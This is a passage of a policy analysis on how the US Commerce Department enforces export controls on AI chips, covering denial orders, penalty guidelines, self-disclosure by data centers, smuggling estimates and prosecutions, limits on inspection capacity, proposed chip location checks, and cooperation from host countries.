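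BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter requiring a license if it sees an unacceptable risk of a forbidden use. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within the limits then in force, so the government imposed the requirement without accusing it of anything. The order to TSMC in November 2024 followed the discovery of its dies in a Huawei processor. BIS doesn't normally publish these letters, so a competitor may not know that one company needs a license for a sale that another can make without one.

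BIS can also suspend a company's licenses or its right to use license exceptions. This is the most direct way to move a company into a stricter tier, because the company would then need individual permission for sales its competitors make freely.

Under the standard terms of a denial order, a company may not take part in any transaction involving items subject to the EAR, and others may not supply it with those items. A data center under such an order could not buy new Nvidia chips and would struggle to get its old ones repaired. BIS can limit an order to certain products, destinations or customers. It can also issue a temporary order without a hearing, for up to 180 days, to prevent an imminent violation.

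ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecom equipment, settled a case over shipments to Iran in March 2017 and accepted a suspended seven-year denial order. BIS activated the order in April 2018 because ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved, and within weeks ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. BIS lifted the order that July, after President Trump intervened and ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replaced its board.

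The End-User Review Committee runs the Entity List and decides on Validated End-User applications. It can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Validated status takes a unanimous vote to grant and only a majority to revoke, so a company can lose the government's trust more easily than it can regain it.

A company can be put on the Entity List without violating the EAR. The committee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company is acting, or may act, against US security or foreign policy interests. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule* describes a May 2025 policy statement that applied this standard to AI. Under the statement, a foreign company could be added to the list if it trained a model for a Chinese company and the model could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

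A listed company can ask in writing for removal, but BIS publishes no list of steps that would lead to it. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS added 143 names between March and October 2025, removed one in November, and made no changes in the first half of 2026. The firm sees export controls increasingly being used as a tool of foreign policy, so some companies' chances of removal may depend more on trade talks than on their own conduct.

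### How past conduct changes a penalty

The penalty guidelines apply to settlements, and penalties in contested cases are usually higher. BIS (2024) rewrote the guidelines in September 2024, and the November 2026 rule did not amend them.

A company fares worse if it acted willfully or recklessly, if its managers knew what was happening, if the violation harmed national security, or if it found a significant violation and deliberately did not disclose it. It fares better if it fixed the problem, cooperated exceptionally well, or would probably have received a license if it had applied.

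Prior penalties, settlements and warning letters count against a company, and the guidelines set no date after which they stop counting. OEE can also attribute violations by a company's owners, directors and officers to the company, which makes it harder for a smuggler to escape a bad record by opening a new firm. A company that buys a business with past violations can usually keep those violations off its own record by looking for, correcting and reporting them.

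OEE considers how good a company's compliance program was when the violation happened and whether it uncovered the problem. A good program can help the company, but if the program found the violation and managers decided not to tell BIS, that counts against it. This could lead some managers to think it is safer not to look for violations. The guidelines partly address this by also penalizing recklessness and ignored warning signs.

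Cooperation includes handing over records kept abroad, reporting related violations and giving information about other companies. A company can also earn credit by agreeing to extend the time limit for bringing a case, though OEE does not hold a refusal against it.

### The base penalty, with and without disclosure

OEE first decides whether a case is "egregious," meaning particularly serious, and then sets a base penalty. The base penalty is at most the legal maximum for an egregious case and at most the value of the sale for other cases. Both limits drop by half if the company reported the violation itself.

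The legal maximum penalty per violation is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed amount, whichever is greater. The fixed amount was $364,992 in 2024 and is now about $374,000, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026). The table shows the highest possible base penalty for one unlicensed sale.

| | Servers worth $4 million | A part worth $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
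| Not egregious, disclosed | $2 million | $25,000 |
| Not egregious, not disclosed | $4 million | $50,000 |
| Egregious, disclosed | $4 million | $187,000 |
| Egregious, not disclosed | $8 million | $374,000 |

Disclosure halves the highest possible base penalty, but it does not guarantee a particular final penalty because OEE can then raise or lower the base, up to the legal maximum. For minor violations, a company that discloses may receive only a warning letter or a letter closing the case.

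Disclosure used to protect sellers of expensive goods more than it does now. The 2016 guidelines capped the base penalty for a disclosed, non-egregious violation at $125,000, according to Steptoe's *New BIS Enforcement Guidance Yields Useful Insight but Few Practical Changes*. For the $4 million sale, the limit is now $2 million, sixteen times as high.

Halving the fine may be too little to make a company disclose a violation. Suppose the company in the $4 million example considers only the fine and expects to pay the highest base penalty whether it discloses or is caught. It then gains from disclosing only if it thinks BIS has more than a 50% chance of finding the violation. That threshold falls to 25% if staying silent would also make the case egregious.

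The guidelines are unclear about how much a failure to disclose counts in deciding whether a case is egregious. They include Factor D in that decision and label it "individual characteristics," but in the list of factors, D is the failure to disclose and individual characteristics are E. This is probably a drafting error, and a correction would help companies.

The Justice Department gives companies a stronger reason to disclose violations. Under a policy its National Security Division adopted in March 2026, prosecutors presume they won't charge a company that discloses a violation to them, cooperates fully and fixes the problem. A company that tells only BIS doesn't get this presumption.

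David Peters, the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, has complained that companies treat penalties "as a mere cost of doing business." The maximum penalty is a fixed amount or twice the value of the sale, whichever is greater, and he wants Congress to raise the fixed amount toward $1.2 million. That would have little effect on large chip orders, because the maximum for any sale above $600,000 already exceeds $1.2 million. If a company earns a 30% profit on a diverted sale and has a 10% chance of being caught, its expected penalty is at most 20% of the sale's value, which is less than its profit. A denial order is a better deterrent because it puts the company's other sales at risk too.

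### Penalties in 2025 and 2026

BIS's largest recent cases involved chip design software and chipmaking equipment rather than AI chips.

| Company | Conduct | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence, July 2025 | Exported chip design tools to a listed Chinese military university that used another name | $95 million to BIS and $45 million in forfeiture |
| Exyte, January 2026 | Its Chinese subsidiary transferred chipmaking items to a listed foundry | $1.5 million |
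| Applied Materials, February 2026 | Shipped equipment from South Korea to SMIC without licenses | $252.5 million |
| Bosch, June 2026 | Supplied Huawei with German-made sensors and software that needed US licenses | About $36 million |

BIS (2026) called the Applied Materials penalty the second-highest in its history. After SMIC was added to the Entity List, Applied Materials moved some assembly and testing to South Korea. Its compliance staff then judged the machines foreign-made under a customs-law test that does not appear in the EAR. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* counts 56 shipments worth about $126 million.

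Applied Materials (2026) attributed the shipments to a "misunderstanding" of the regulations, but BIS imposed the maximum penalty allowed by law. Most settlements are well below the maximum, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*. The amount suggests that BIS considered the case egregious, since the base penalty in a non-egregious case would have been at most $126 million. Self-disclosure would have capped the base penalty at the same amount even in an egregious case, but Alvarez & Marsal report that the government discovered the violations itself.

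The company must also conduct two internal audits of its China-related equipment sales and send BIS the findings, along with certifications, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement With Applied Materials* (2026). It must continue its compliance training and keep a way for employees to report concerns. A three-year denial order is suspended as long as the company keeps to the settlement. The order is a strong threat, but BIS relies on the company's own audits to learn whether to carry it out. The guidelines also allow outside audits, which would have been a better choice after the company's compliance staff failed.

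The Cadence case shows why a company's own discoveries matter. Its lawyers found signs that a customer was the listed university under another name, and worked to drop that customer. Cadence still exported to another organization linked to the customer. BIS said this violated General Prohibition 10, the ban on dealing in items connected with a known violation.

The Exyte settlement, which Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes without naming the company, was much smaller. But it was based on an in-country transfer, which BIS now says also occurs when a data center starts being used for a forbidden purpose.

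The Justice Department declined to charge Bosch, citing the company's disclosure of its violations and its cooperation. BIS still blamed Bosch's small compliance team for failing to deal with a 2020 change to the foreign direct product rule. The case is encouraging for companies considering disclosure, but Bosch's penalty can't be compared directly with Applied Materials' because penalties depend on the value of the shipments.

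### Should a data center report its older rentals?

No known published BIS penalty involves a data center that rented out computing power. But in November 2026 BIS claimed that section 744.23 had since 2023 covered chips for data centers with a majority Chinese user, and said that companies in breach "should submit a voluntary self disclosure."

Many operators had relied on BIS's advice, dating from 2009, that the EAR don't cover computing services. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments "contestable." An operator must therefore decide whether to report conduct that it may reasonably believe was legal.

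Under the guidelines, OEE often closes a case with no action or a warning letter if the violation was a good-faith misreading of the rules and there were no aggravating factors. An operator that can show it followed published advice has a good argument that it did not act willfully. That argument is much weaker for rentals after November 2026, because BIS has now announced its interpretation.

Not reporting is risky because the guidelines define an "apparent violation" as an actual or possible one. If an operator finds in its records that one Chinese company used 60% of its chips and decides not to report it, OEE could treat this as a deliberate failure to disclose. The operator could reply that it found no violation, but it should record the legal reasoning for that conclusion now rather than reconstruct it after a subpoena.

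Disclosure also has drawbacks. The operator would be giving BIS the names of its customers, perhaps in violation of local privacy law, and even a warning letter would stay on its record. The possible penalty is also hard to estimate, because the guidelines value a lease by its rent but don't specify whether selling computing time counts as a lease. Suppose a Norwegian operator bought 1,000 H100s for $30 million and rented 600 of them to a Chinese company for a year at $2.50 per chip-hour, earning $13.1 million. If the case is not egregious and the operator discloses it, the highest base penalty is $15 million if OEE uses the price of the chips, or about $6.6 million if it uses the rent.

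Under General Prohibition 10, an operator that concludes its chips arrived in violation of the rules may not knowingly keep using or servicing them without permission. The relief BIS gave in May 2026 for chips already in place covers servicing, as NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports, but BIS can end it. A company that reports a violation can ask under the EAR for permission to keep using the items, which may be a data center's best reason to disclose.

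An operator that delays reporting a violation risks losing credit for disclosure, because a report earns none if the government has already learned of the violation from someone else and started investigating. The chip supplier may report first. The operator also can't count on the time limit expiring soon, since BIS normally has five years to bring a case. BIS could pursue a December 2023 violation until December 2028, and it has asked Congress to double the limit.

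BIS could learn far more about older rentals, including who has been using the chips, if it promised to close these cases without penalty. The promise could cover rentals that began before 19 November 2026 in reliance on BIS's published advice, if the operator reported them by a fixed date. It would not help anyone who had lied to a supplier. Without such a promise, some honest operators will probably stay silent.

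### Threats against countries

BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule with import restrictions, a lower status in the export control system, and new license requirements for advanced chips. It has also mentioned the Entity List and temporary export bans for the foreign companies and people involved.

Downgrading a country would affect many companies that have nothing to do with chips. Singapore, for example, belongs to Country Group A:6, whose members can receive some sensitive goods under License Exception STA. If BIS moved Singapore out of the group, an aircraft repair firm there might need licenses for parts because a local data center had served a prohibited customer.

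The threat may still work, because a government can inspect data centers and share company records in ways that BIS can't. But BIS has not defined "tolerate," so a government doesn't know how many cases it can miss before BIS acts. BIS also hasn't published a way for a country to regain its status. In February 2026 BIS took Cambodia out of the arms-embargo group, but only to follow a State Department decision on arms sales. BIS should act against the companies involved first, and downgrade a country only if its government refuses to help.

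### Is this a record-based tier?

These measures make a company's duties depend on its record. Applied Materials must now submit audits and certifications to BIS that its competitors don't have to, and these extra duties will end after three years if it complies. Its suspended denial order is the closest thing in the current system to a strict compliance tier with set terms for leaving.

For most companies, the consequences of a bad record are much less predictable. BIS doesn't publish compliance scores, and its penalty guidelines don't cover how a settlement or warning letter affects a later license application. A company with a bad record also doesn't automatically lose the benefits that depend on where it is headquartered, such as the exclusion for US companies in Malaysia.

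A good compliance record gets a company little except a smaller penalty after something goes wrong. The record may also be badly out of date. Cadence committed its violations between 2015 and 2020 but wasn't penalized until 2025, so a tier system based on published penalties would have classed it as reliable for a decade.

BIS has reasons to keep some discretion. A detailed score would help smugglers work out how much they could get away with, and some listings rest on intelligence that officials can't reveal. However, BIS could publish what a company must do to regain better treatment without revealing how it detects violations. For example, it could let a warning letter lapse after five years without another violation, and tell a listed company which owners, customers or contracts it must give up before the committee will reconsider its case.

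## Paperwork costs, smuggling and the limits of enforcement

BIS can hold a violation against a company only if it discovers it, and it has few people to look for violations. Supporters of giving reliable companies lighter duties argue that lighter duties save exporters paperwork and let officials concentrate on doubtful buyers. Testing that argument requires knowing how much work the rules cause, how many chips are smuggled despite them and how many inspectors BIS has.

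### What BIS counts as paperwork

BIS estimates the paperwork each new rule will create. For its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, it expected 100 more license applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when officials no longer presume a refusal. At the estimated 29.7 minutes per application, these would take 49.5 hours, but the rule lists a total of 28.3 hours. According to PolicyRisk, BIS estimated 38 hours for the 75 applications it expected from the April 2026 extension for chip designers.

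BIS also estimates the burden of its general licensing and enforcement reports. PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks OK to Keep Tracking Export Shenanigans* (2026) gives totals of 2,224,151 respondents and 97,456 hours, an average of less than three minutes per respondent. The estimates for individual responses range from five seconds to four hours.

These estimates greatly understate the work a chip seller does. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the burden includes the effort of producing and keeping information as well as filling in the form. Half an hour is not enough time to prepare the nine certifications that the January rule requires.

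BIS also did not estimate how the January rule would affect small companies. The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires such a study only when an agency has to ask for public comments before issuing a rule, and Congress exempted export control rules from that step.

The fixed cost of a customer-check program is hardest on small sellers. Suppose a distributor pays one compliance manager $150,000 a year and spends $50,000 on screening software, legal advice and site visits. If it sells $10 million worth of servers a year, the program costs 2% of its sales. A distributor with sales of $2 billion could spend ten times as much on compliance, and that would be only 0.1% of its sales. If both earn a profit of 5% on sales before these costs, compliance takes 40% of the small distributor's profit and 2% of the large one's.

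### Waiting for a license

The wait for a license can cost far more than the application. Under the EAR, BIS has nine days to do an initial review of an application. Other departments then have 30 days to respond, and within 90 days BIS must decide or refer the application to the president. These deadlines pause in a few situations, such as while the applicant answers questions. In fiscal year 2023, BIS handled roughly 40,000 applications, which took 38 days on average.

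Exporters now report much longer waits. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed 31 technology companies between January and March 2026 for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. Of these companies, 56% reported that reviews took more than 180 days on average, and a third reported averages of at least 300 days. Only 22% reported averages within the 90-day limit.

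The survey probably overstates the problem. Three industry associations distributed it, and companies with bad experiences had more reason to answer. About two thirds of the respondents were in the semiconductor industry, while the 38-day average covers every kind of controlled product. But 78% of respondents said their own waits had grown over the past year, which a difference in products can't easily explain.

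A delay costs a data center rental income. One that could rent out 1,000 H100s at $2.50 per chip-hour would forgo up to $2.3 million over 38 days and up to $10.8 million over 180 days. Delays also hurt sellers. More than half of the companies in the survey had lost business because of delays, and 62% said delays had damaged relationships with existing customers. Among those that gave a figure, 76% had more than $10 million in exports waiting for a decision.

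Some of the delay is unrelated to the number of applications. Several respondents told CSIS that applications, mainly for China, seemed to sit at the final stage until BIS's leaders settled their policy. Companies that export mainly to China reported a median wait of 210 days, compared with 135 days for the others, though there were only seven of those. Hiring more licensing officers would do little to speed up applications awaiting a political decision.

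Small companies are probably worse off, although the survey can't show it because 94% of respondents had more than 500 employees. Several large companies had hired law firms with personal connections at BIS just to learn the status of an application, which a start-up with one order can seldom afford to do.

### How many chips reach China illegally

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so researchers estimate the number from press reports, court cases and market evidence. In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds, and possibly a few thousand, controlled AI chips into China that year. It thought independent entrepreneurs were behind most of the trade (CNAS 2023).

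CNAS's next estimate was far higher. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It uses a probabilistic model, which gives each unknown quantity a range of values and then combines them. Grunewald and Fist also point to the incentives to smuggle. They argue that American chips are faster and easier to program than the ones China can buy legally, and that people who smuggled other US technology there have rarely faced penalties.

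The range is wide because the uncertainties multiply. In an invented example, known cases add up to 30,000 chips. If 30% of those chips reached China and known cases are 80% of all cases, the total that reached China is about 11,000. If all of them reached China and known cases are 10% of all cases, the total is 300,000. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, names the same two quantities as the main uncertainties in its own work on chip smuggling.

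Megaspeed, which buys Nvidia chips for data centers in Southeast Asia, shows how large these unknowns are. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and of suspicions that some of the chips went to China. An estimate that counts 1% of those chips as smuggled will differ greatly from one that counts 20%.

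These estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies legally rented abroad before November 2026. A fall in smuggling would not show that restricted companies had less computing power, since some may have rented it instead.

### How the accused smugglers passed the checks

US prosecutors brought at least five cases over diverted AI chips between August 2025 and March 2026. Morrison Foerster describes the three from 2025, and Alvarez & Marsal describes the two from 2026. Except where a defendant has pleaded guilty, these are allegations.

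| Case | Alleged scale | How the defendants allegedly got past the checks |
|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, August 2025 | About $1 million from one Chinese company, plus other payments | Described the chips as uncontrolled goods and named freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia as the buyers |
| Janford Realtor, November 2025 | Nearly $4 million in transfers from China | Ordered through a front company in Florida and wrote fake contracts with users in Malaysia and Thailand |
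| Operation Gatekeeper, December 2025 | At least $160 million in chips | Claimed that the customers were in the United States, Taiwan or Thailand, then relabeled the chips in US warehouses |
| Server company executive, March 2026 | $2.5 billion in servers | Sold through an intermediary in Southeast Asia |
| Thai front company, March 2026 | Not stated | Bought the chips through a company in Thailand |

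The first two schemes should have been easy to catch. ALX Solutions was founded 20 days after BIS began to require licenses for the chips, and the money came from companies that were not named in the shipping papers. Its customers had no history of using such chips and no equipment to run them. Janford Realtor had no legitimate business in chips, so its suppliers needed only to ask why it wanted AI processors. BIS published most of these warning signs in its May 2025 guidance, after much of the alleged smuggling had taken place.

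BIS caught ALX Solutions once, when the company failed an end-use check in Singapore. In such a check, an official visits the place where the goods should be. But prosecutors say the exports ran for nearly three years, from October 2022 to July 2025.

Operation Gatekeeper exposed a gap in customer checks. A sale from one American company to another is not an export, so the seller needs no license and may check the customer only briefly. The network allegedly used straw purchasers, people who buy in their own name for someone else, and moved the chips through American warehouses. Workers there replaced the manufacturer's labels with those of an invented brand, and the chips were listed on export papers as "adapters" or "contactor controllers". One defendant who pleaded guilty had received more than $50 million from China.

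The $2.5 billion case is much more worrying because the seller was Super Micro, an American server maker, rather than a front company. Prosecutors charged a Super Micro co-founder, who was then a senior vice president, and two other people. They allege that the group put thousands of dummy servers in a warehouse so that auditors would find the expected number of machines. If so, the company had a customer check and inspectors visited, but some of the people being audited knew what the inspectors would count.

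Inspectors could have detected this trick by switching on a random sample of servers and comparing the serial numbers stored in the chips with the sales records. That takes longer than counting boxes, and the inspector has to know how to do it.

If a server with eight chips cost $300,000, the $2.5 billion in the alleged scheme would buy about 67,000 chips, more than six times the low end of CNAS's range for all of 2024. The case was not yet public when CNAS published its study, which suggests that much smuggling had gone undetected. But the known cases can't show how skilled most smugglers are, because investigators find the clumsy ones first.

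None of the five cases concerns rented computing power. In a different kind of case, three people, including a US soldier, pleaded guilty after they let overseas technology workers, believed to be North Korean, use their credentials to log in to American company networks. Prosecutors charged them with conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and could use the same theory against a customer that lies to a data center about its owners, whatever courts decide about BIS's power over cloud services.

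### How much BIS can inspect

Morrison Foerster reports that Congress raised BIS's budget by 23% for fiscal year 2026 and set aside several million dollars for semiconductor enforcement. The budget rose from about $191 million to about $235 million, which has to cover all of BIS's work, including licensing and rule-writing. The server diversion alleged in March 2026 is worth more than ten times the new budget.

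BIS has had roughly 150 criminal investigators in recent years and about a dozen export control officers posted abroad. In 2023 a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Visiting agents and embassy staff also carry out end-use checks, and BIS completed about 1,500 in fiscal year 2023. These checks covered every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts, so only some concerned AI chips.

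BIS also gets leads that take fewer staff to find, from whistleblowers and from cargo that port officials hold for inspection. Investors have begun to look into compliance too. About a week after the March indictment, shareholders sued Super Micro in a class action, claiming that it had hidden how many of its sales to Chinese companies broke export rules and how weak its compliance program was. Fear of such a suit gives directors a reason to examine compliance more closely than BIS has time to.

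### Does lighter treatment free inspectors?

Supporters of trusted tiers say the tiers let officials spend less time on reliable companies and more on risky ones. Commerce expected about 1,000 extra license applications a year after it ended Samsung's and SK hynix's validated status, so a tier of that size would save about 1,000 reviews a year. If each review takes ten hours, that is 10,000 hours, the work of five or six people. If a visit takes 40 hours including travel and the report, officials could use those hours to make 250 more visits a year, an increase of a sixth over the number BIS made in 2023.

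But BIS can't simply reassign licensing officers in Washington as inspectors in Johor. It would have to move the money, post people abroad and train them, and host governments would have to let them in. A tier that replaces licenses with reports also creates work, because staff have to read the reports.

Even if BIS could shift visits away from trusted companies, the benefit would depend on which companies it trusts. Suppose 1,000 companies receive chips and BIS trusts 600 of them. Six of the trusted companies divert chips, as do 40 of the other 400. BIS can make 300 visits a year, and visiting a diverter always exposes it. BIS can visit all companies at the same rate, or make 30 visits to the trusted group and 270 to the rest.

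| Situation | Found with equal visits | Found with most visits to untrusted companies |
|---|---|---|
| Six trusted diverters and 40 others | 14 companies | 27 companies |
| 20 of the 40 have obtained trusted status | 14 companies | 15 companies |
| Each trusted diverter moves 1,000 chips and each of the others 50 | 2,400 chips | 1,650 chips |

In the first row, shifting the visits nearly doubles the number of diverters that BIS finds. In the second, 20 dishonest companies swap places with 20 honest ones, and nearly all of the gain disappears. In the third, the trusted group is as honest as BIS hoped, but its members are so large that BIS finds fewer smuggled chips than if it had visited everyone equally.

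The third row matters most for AI chips because the companies most likely to gain trusted status buy the most. The largest of the five prosecutions concerned an executive of an established American company, which a test based on headquarters would have put in the group with lighter requirements. So the claim holds if trusted companies divert less, dishonest ones find it hard to gain trusted status, and BIS keeps the inspectors it frees and sends its inspectors where the most chips could go missing.

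Inspectors also can't tell from a visit who rents a data center's chips. A tier frees staff to find out only if licensing officers can read access logs and payment records.

CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes that the government certify chip distributors and require sellers to use shipping companies it has approved in advance. Digital waybills would replace the easily forged papers that travel with a cargo. Trusted status would bring additional duties, since the shipping companies would have to report to BIS. These measures would have made Operation Gatekeeper harder to carry out, provided that certified distributors also checked their American customers, but they would have done much less to stop an executive inside the company that sells the servers.

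### Checking a chip's location

If BIS could verify the location of chips remotely, it would need fewer site visits and exporters might file fewer reports. The Chip Security Act would require BIS to set up security mechanisms for controlled AI chips. According to Alvarez & Marsal, these include on-site audits or inventories, periodic statements from license holders, and location checks by "ping", a short message that a chip must respond to. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion.

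The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a version in the Senate. The bill is not known to have become law, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The method relies on the fact that a smuggler can delay a signal but can't make it travel faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key unique to that chip and returns it. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the answer reaches a server in Singapore after 2 milliseconds, the signal covered at most 400 kilometers round trip, so the chip is within 200 kilometers. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so an answer from a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

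Network traffic can make a compliant chip look farther away than it is, so the test needs trusted servers near the data centers and repeated measurements. The test can confirm that a chip is in southern Malaysia, but not which building in Johor it is in.

The secret key is the weakest point. If a smuggler extracts it from a chip, a computer in Malaysia can use it to answer location checks while the chip is in China. Chipmakers can make extraction difficult by storing the key in protected hardware. Chips already sold are a harder problem because they may need new software, and a smuggler won't install an update that reveals the chip's location.

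A chip that doesn't respond may be in China, or it may be broken, in storage or in a data center that keeps its machines off the internet for security. If BIS tracked a million chips and 1% of those that hadn't been smuggled failed to respond in a given month, it would get about 10,000 false alarms, far more than it could check in person. It would do better to look for groups of chips from one order that stop responding at the same time, and ask the buyer to explain before sending an officer.

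Location checks would have been very useful against the alleged dummy servers, because a replica without a working chip can't sign anything. They would not help with rented computing power, because a chip in Johor reports the same location whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Hangzhou.

Buyers may also distrust the technology. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers called for tracking features. Foreign data center operators may reasonably fear that a chip able to report its location could also report other things or switch itself off. Publishing the design so that outside engineers can test it would ease some of that fear.

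Location checks will reduce paperwork only if BIS drops other requirements in exchange. If license holders must still file statements, pass audits and send monthly reports, the checks will only add another duty. BIS could offer a data center in Malaysia fewer site visits, or a faster license for its next order, if the center's existing chips respond to the checks regularly. The company couldn't easily fake that record, and a small operator could build it as cheaply as a large one.

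### Permits and checks in host countries

Police and customs officers in Malaysia and Singapore can enter buildings there and seize goods, which BIS can't do. They can also check whether a shipment arrived.

Malaysia's export permit for American AI chips requires companies to notify the authorities at least 30 days before a shipment. This covers smugglers who bring servers to Malaysia and send them on to China, if they declare the goods honestly. It doesn't cover chips that stay in Malaysia and serve a foreign customer over the internet, or chips that never enter Malaysia, as when a smuggler writes "Malaysia" on a contract and ships the goods to Hong Kong.

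Malaysia could catch that last kind of fraud with the import reports that its trade minister announced in November. If American records showed 5,000 servers leaving for Malaysia and Malaysian records showed only 3,000 arriving, officials in both countries would know that 2,000 were unaccounted for. No single seller could notice that discrepancy. Honest data centers would have little extra work if both governments accepted the same list of serial numbers, but that work would double if each required its own form.

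In February 2025, Singapore prosecutors used ordinary criminal law to charge three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to server suppliers about who would finally use the machines. The servers, worth about $390 million according to a minister, went on to Malaysia. Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls as such, but a buyer there who gives an American seller a false end-user certificate can be prosecuted for fraud.

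Data centers bring these governments investment and jobs, and neither wants to enforce US rules against its largest trading partner. But the November threats from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) push them toward cooperation. BIS could also offer incentives, such as faster license decisions for data centers that a host government has inspected. It would need to repeat a few inspections itself each year, because a government that wants investment has a reason to approve data centers too easily.

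### Do strict rules send buyers to Chinese suppliers?

American companies argue that a buyer who can't get an American product in time will buy a foreign one. In the CSIS survey, 88% of companies said that foreign competitors made comparable products, and 65% named China as one of those competitors' home countries. Allied governments mostly decided on licenses within 60 days, according to respondents who knew, while American reviews took six to twelve months or longer. One company in five was restructuring its business to avoid products covered by certain export control entries.

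On this view, lost sales also harm security. American companies would have less money for research, Chinese suppliers would gain customers and experience, and Washington would lose the power to cut off buyers' supply.

The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports strict chip controls, replies that China has too few chips to replace American ones. It says Huawei can make only 200,000 AI chips a year, while Chinese demand for Nvidia's H20 alone was an estimated 1.8 million. It adds that China gets over 90% of its AI computing power from Western chips, and argues that every chip sold to China is one that an American company can't buy.

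The group's production figure is out of date, since Huawei reportedly shipped 572,000 AI processors in the first half of 2026, nearly three times what the group thought possible in a full year. The comparison with demand still partly holds, because Chinese buyers would probably take most of those processors, leaving few for a data center in Jakarta that has to wait for an American license.

The argument about scarce chips holds as long as factories can't keep up with orders. Nvidia then loses little by refusing one buyer because it can sell the same chip to another. If supply catches up, each refused sale will mean lost revenue, and the industry's case will become much stronger.

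The survey is weaker evidence about AI chips than about the rest of the semiconductor industry. Its respondents sell many kinds of products, and a buyer of chipmaking tools or ordinary components can often turn to a Japanese or European company. Few companies outside the United States sell anything close to Nvidia's best processors. Lost sales in China are also partly the purpose of the controls. The US government has put a 25% tariff on certain chips that enter the United States on their way to approved Chinese buyers, which raises the price of the sales it allows.

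The industry's complaint is most convincing when a low-risk buyer waits half a year for a license that BIS then grants. A faster decision in such a case gives China no chips, and the American seller may keep its customer. CSIS could not separate those cases from applications for China, but BIS could do so by publishing its review times for each destination.
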